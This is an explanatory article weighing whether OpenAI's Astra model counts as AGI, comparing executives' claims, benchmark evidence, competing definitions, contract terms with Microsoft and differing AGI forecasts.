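OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". In an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he said people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was less sure which model would count as AGI. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁* by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold.

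Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, soon agreed. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and had 400,000 more coming, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, which is not part of any of the main definitions of AGI.

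The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. It assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

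Hacker News user intenex was ready to call Astra an AGI because it had scored almost perfectly on the best-known test of progress towards AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, which made the test, called Astra a "step-function change" but not an AGI, and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also found Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had urged for years. But he wrote that outsiders did not know how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He suggested trying Astra on ten tasks from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.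 They agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours and writing a prize-worthy book.

Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. One involves turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Within days, according to the AGI Society, Astra had done this for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This came close to part of the task, but completing it requires a system to handle arbitrary proofs, not just one. The solution came from a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model, and the Society warns against crediting Astra with that model's work.

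### Astra judged by each definition

The table applies the main definitions to Astra at its release. The last row describes the view that much earlier models count as AGI.

| What AGI requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency: acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in one set of games; no similar evidence for most other skills | Not established |
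| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Works out unfamiliar games as it plays | Adaptive to some degree; the definition sets no threshold |
| Lasting learning from experience | Invents a notation for a task, then loses it | Not met by the model alone |
| The ability profile of a well-educated adult | Leads in mathematics but not in software engineering; no published score on the ten domains | None possible yet |
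| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not established |
| Open-ended use of language | Can attempt almost any request that someone puts into words | Met, as it was by earlier models |

The case that Astra is AGI is strongest under the first definition. Astra would qualify if AGI meant only learning the games in ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, but ARC Prize's definition covers every human skill, and nobody has made the same comparison for skills such as bookkeeping or Portuguese.

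Wang's definition allows degrees of intelligence, so it can support a claim that Astra adapts better than its predecessor but not a claim that AGI has arrived. Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has a threshold, which Astra would fail to meet if there were even one task that people can learn and Astra can't.

The best evidence about Astra's capacity for lasting learning concerns the shorthand it invents to keep track of a game. In *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out that Astra discards this notation after use and can't build on it in later tasks. A person who invented a good notation would keep it. Software around the model could save the notation in a file, and leading models have improved at a board game by keeping notes between plays. The verdict on lasting learning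 could therefore change if Astra were judged together with its files.

The ability profile is harder to judge, because Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra. If Astra scored zero for long-term memory storage, as earlier models did, it would not be an AGI under their scheme even with full marks for everything else. Broader averages don't settle the matter, because they disagree about whether Astra was an advance at all. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, though Fable leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering alone. According to TNW, the Artificial Analysis index gave Astra 61, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Fable.

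The two scores in the economic row come from OpenAI. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. A system that solves nearly all of them is better at such problems than almost anybody, but few people earn their living by solving them. The AutomationBench score of 41.4 per cent leaves much more room for improvement, though without a human score on the same tasks, we can't tell whether people would do better.

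An employer would also want to know how often the work is right. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80 per cent. On one of Artificial Analysis's tests, which weights tasks by economic importance, Astra scored about 80 Elo points *below* its predecessor. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict the result of a direct comparison:

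expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>80/400</sup>) ≈ 0.39

Judges would therefore be expected to prefer Astra's work in about 39 of 100 comparisons. A later test might well reverse this result, but losing ground on paid work makes Astra a strange candidate for AGI under a definition based on such work.

Evidence from the labour market is mixed and mostly concerns earlier models. According to Huxiu, a European Central Bank survey found that companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent lower than expected. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months, partly because it fell behind with the rent.

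OpenAI also changed five scores in its launch post after it went online, TNW reports, citing an investigation by *Fortune*. It changed Astra's rate of made-up answers on one test from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent, then back again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. That reasonably explains small changes, but such variation makes it harder to apply any definition with a sharp pass mark.

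### The claim that AGI was already here

Some people thought the announcements came years late. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things their developers hadn't directly trained them to do. Musser explains that a model can't predict the next word well without learning a great deal about the world, so training on this one task produces a wide range of abilities. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but not very good at anything.

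Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the stronger claim that AI already has human-level intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, early 2026). Their evidence was how well current models do across many fields. (This Chen is a philosopher, not the Chen who defines intelligence as prediction.) They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human would meet that standard. They also answered the objection that models learn inefficiently, arguing that needing far more data than a person doesn't cancel the abilities a model ends up with.

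Chen and his colleagues would credit a skill however the system acquired it, whereas Chollet would discount it because of the data that produced it. Ordinary practice gives their view some support, since a patient doesn't think less of a surgeon who took ten years to qualify instead of six. But the patient can also assume that the surgeon will cope with something slightly unusual, because people who have learned surgery usually can. Whether the same is true of a model has to be tested, and a high score on familiar work doesn't show it. So Chen and his colleagues can be right that AI already performs at human level in many fields, while someone who cares about learning waits for other evidence.

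Both groups would agree about most of what the models can do, but that agreement does little to settle whether they are AGI. Ben Goertzel, for example, finds that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only things he could do himself, though faster. An employer might regard a machine that does everything Goertzel can, but faster, as AGI.

### Moving the goalposts

Anyone who refuses to call Astra an AGI can expect the old accusation of moving the goalposts. Musser recalls that each time a machine did something that had seemed to need intelligence, such as winning at chess or Go or holding a conversation, people redefined intelligence to exclude the machine. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's imitation game in 2025, most researchers did not conclude that the search for AGI was over.

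One reply is that people can rightly replace a test that turns out not to measure what they thought it did. Suppose a sailing club admits only swimmers and tests applicants by asking them to cross the pool. If an applicant walks across the shallow end, the club has good reason to repeat the test in deep water, because it always wanted to know whether she could swim. If she then swims across the deep end and the club asks for butterfly, she can fairly complain that it has raised the requirement.

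ARC Prize can defend its new, harder tests on the grounds that its goal is still efficient learning. This defence works only if critics can say what the old test missed. A critic who rejects every test as soon as a machine passes it, and never says what would count as AGI, is using a definition that no machine could satisfy.

In the other reply, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argues that a vague boundary matters more as one gets closer to it. A driver leaving Paris for the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the mountains begin, but in the foothills two passengers can disagree about whether they have arrived, even though neither has changed their mind about what a mountain is. Two definitions of AGI that are five years of progress apart would have seemed interchangeable in 1990. By 2026, whether Brockman was right could depend on which one is used.

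This undermines the Huxiu essay's argument that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, since nobody would argue about it if it had. If Irving is right, the disagreement should be worst close to the boundary and for some time after it. People can also keep disagreeing after the facts are settled. Astronomers who disagreed in 2006 about whether Pluto was a planet had the same data on its size and orbit.

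People can also move the goalposts by making AGI easier to claim. Musser writes that the leading AI companies, unlike the critics of earlier decades, have been trying to collapse the distinction between machine and human. An executive who counts popularity as evidence of AGI is moving the goalposts as much as a sceptic who makes the standard harder to meet.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract

For several years, whether OpenAI had built AGI was also a legal question. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for the right to use OpenAI's technology, but that right excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Declaring AGI could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models. The later agreement that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit made it harder to declare.

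In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration. The panel would have less to gain from the decision, but it would still have to decide what AGI meant. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 the companies had replaced the trigger with a fixed term. Despite their opposed interests, they can agree on when a fixed term has ended, although that date has nothing to do with intelligence.

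When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was officially declaring AGI, he answered that the word was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. The technology writer M. G. Siegler found this flippant because he thought OpenAI's contract had done much to make the term so loaded. The change does remove one reason for distrust, since declaring AGI no longer shifts a contractual advantage from Microsoft to OpenAI. But a claim with no contractual consequences also needs less evidence than one that a panel would have examined.

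### How the wording moves the date

Forecasts of AGI vary even more than the announcements. The most striking example is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, whose main results Aguilera Briones reports. The median date by which respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. They gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

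The second milestone applied nearly the same standard to occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Different respondents, chosen at random, answered the two questions, so a difference in expertise is an unlikely explanation. People probably read "task" as something a machine can finish at a desk, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a plumber and all the odd situations they deal with.

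Metaculus, a forecasting website, has had two well-known questions about AGI, and their rules differ in a way directly relevant to learning.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Do well on the SAT mathematics exam and on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Do well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems |
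| Practical task | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

Only the easier question limits how much experience a system may use to learn something. The harder one requires a body instead. A robot with fixed settings might satisfy it without learning anything beyond the instructions for the car, and a language model that learned as fast as any person would fail it because it has no hands. A forecaster who defines AGI by learning can't use either question's date to predict when AGI will arrive. The rules are also out of date, since the Loebner Prize no longer exists.

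More recent forecasts vary just as widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) said 2047. Anthropic, by contrast, has expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company describes this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of that date.

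Anthropic and the panel disagree about how fast AI is improving, but some of the gap between their forecasts may come from the words "most" and "every". If there were 300 occupations, and AI overtook the best professionals in ten of them each year starting in 2025, it would have passed them in half the occupations by 2040 and in all of them by 2055. Two forecasters who agreed on this timetable would still give dates 15 years apart if one was forecasting "most" occupations and the other "every" occupation. If a few occupations took much longer than the rest, the date for "every" would be later still, but the date for "most" would not change.

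All these milestones are mainly about performance, so Chollet's forecasts are a useful contrast. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), drawing on The Decoder, reports that he brought forward his forecast of AGI after Astra's results. His own words, which another Hacker News user quoted in reply to intenex, are about the ARC-AGI-3 test. He had expected a leading model to master it in about a year, depending on how hard developers targeted it. It took six months, so he described progress as "about 2x faster than I anticipated".

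How far that should move a date for AGI depends on what else the forecaster thinks is missing. Suppose that in March 2026 a forecaster allowed one year for ARC-AGI-3 and five more for everything after it, and so expected AGI in March 2032. If the first step took only six months and the remaining steps still take five years, the new date is September 2031. If the remaining steps also take half as long, it is March 2029. The test result is the same in both cases, so the two and a half years between the dates depend on whether the forecaster thinks efficient play in grid games and the rest of general intelligence improve together.

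### Choosing the definition first

Aguilera Briones proposes settling on a definition before judging any claim that depends on it. His framework scores a candidate definition on five criteria for how well it would serve as a public standard. An audit then covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check the result from outside, and who may revise it. He wants governments in particular to be able to contest a definition written by foreign companies before attaching rules or contracts to it.

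He tried the framework on a claim much like the one in *Nature*, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim does not specify which adults, which tasks, or what help the adults and the systems may use. Only definitions based on task performance supported it, while those based on levels of capability, human test profiles or skill acquisition did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and one position holds that no such claim should get a yes-or-no answer.

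These results rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra gets the same verdict under the skill-acquisition definition, but for a different reason. The earlier systems did badly on ARC Prize's tests, whereas Astra did well on one that the foundation considers too narrow to count as proof. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he says other people need to apply the framework before anyone can call it validated.

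Fixing a definition in advance stops people from choosing one to suit a result they have already seen, but they can still choose one they expect to be met. Huang could have announced in January that AGI meant popular AI agents and then waited. The audit helps by identifying who gains from the choice, but it can only expose that interest, not remove it. Marcus and Brundage found a simpler protection. Each stands to lose money if the other is right, the ten tasks and the deadline of the end of 2027 were public from the start, and neither can change the terms alone.
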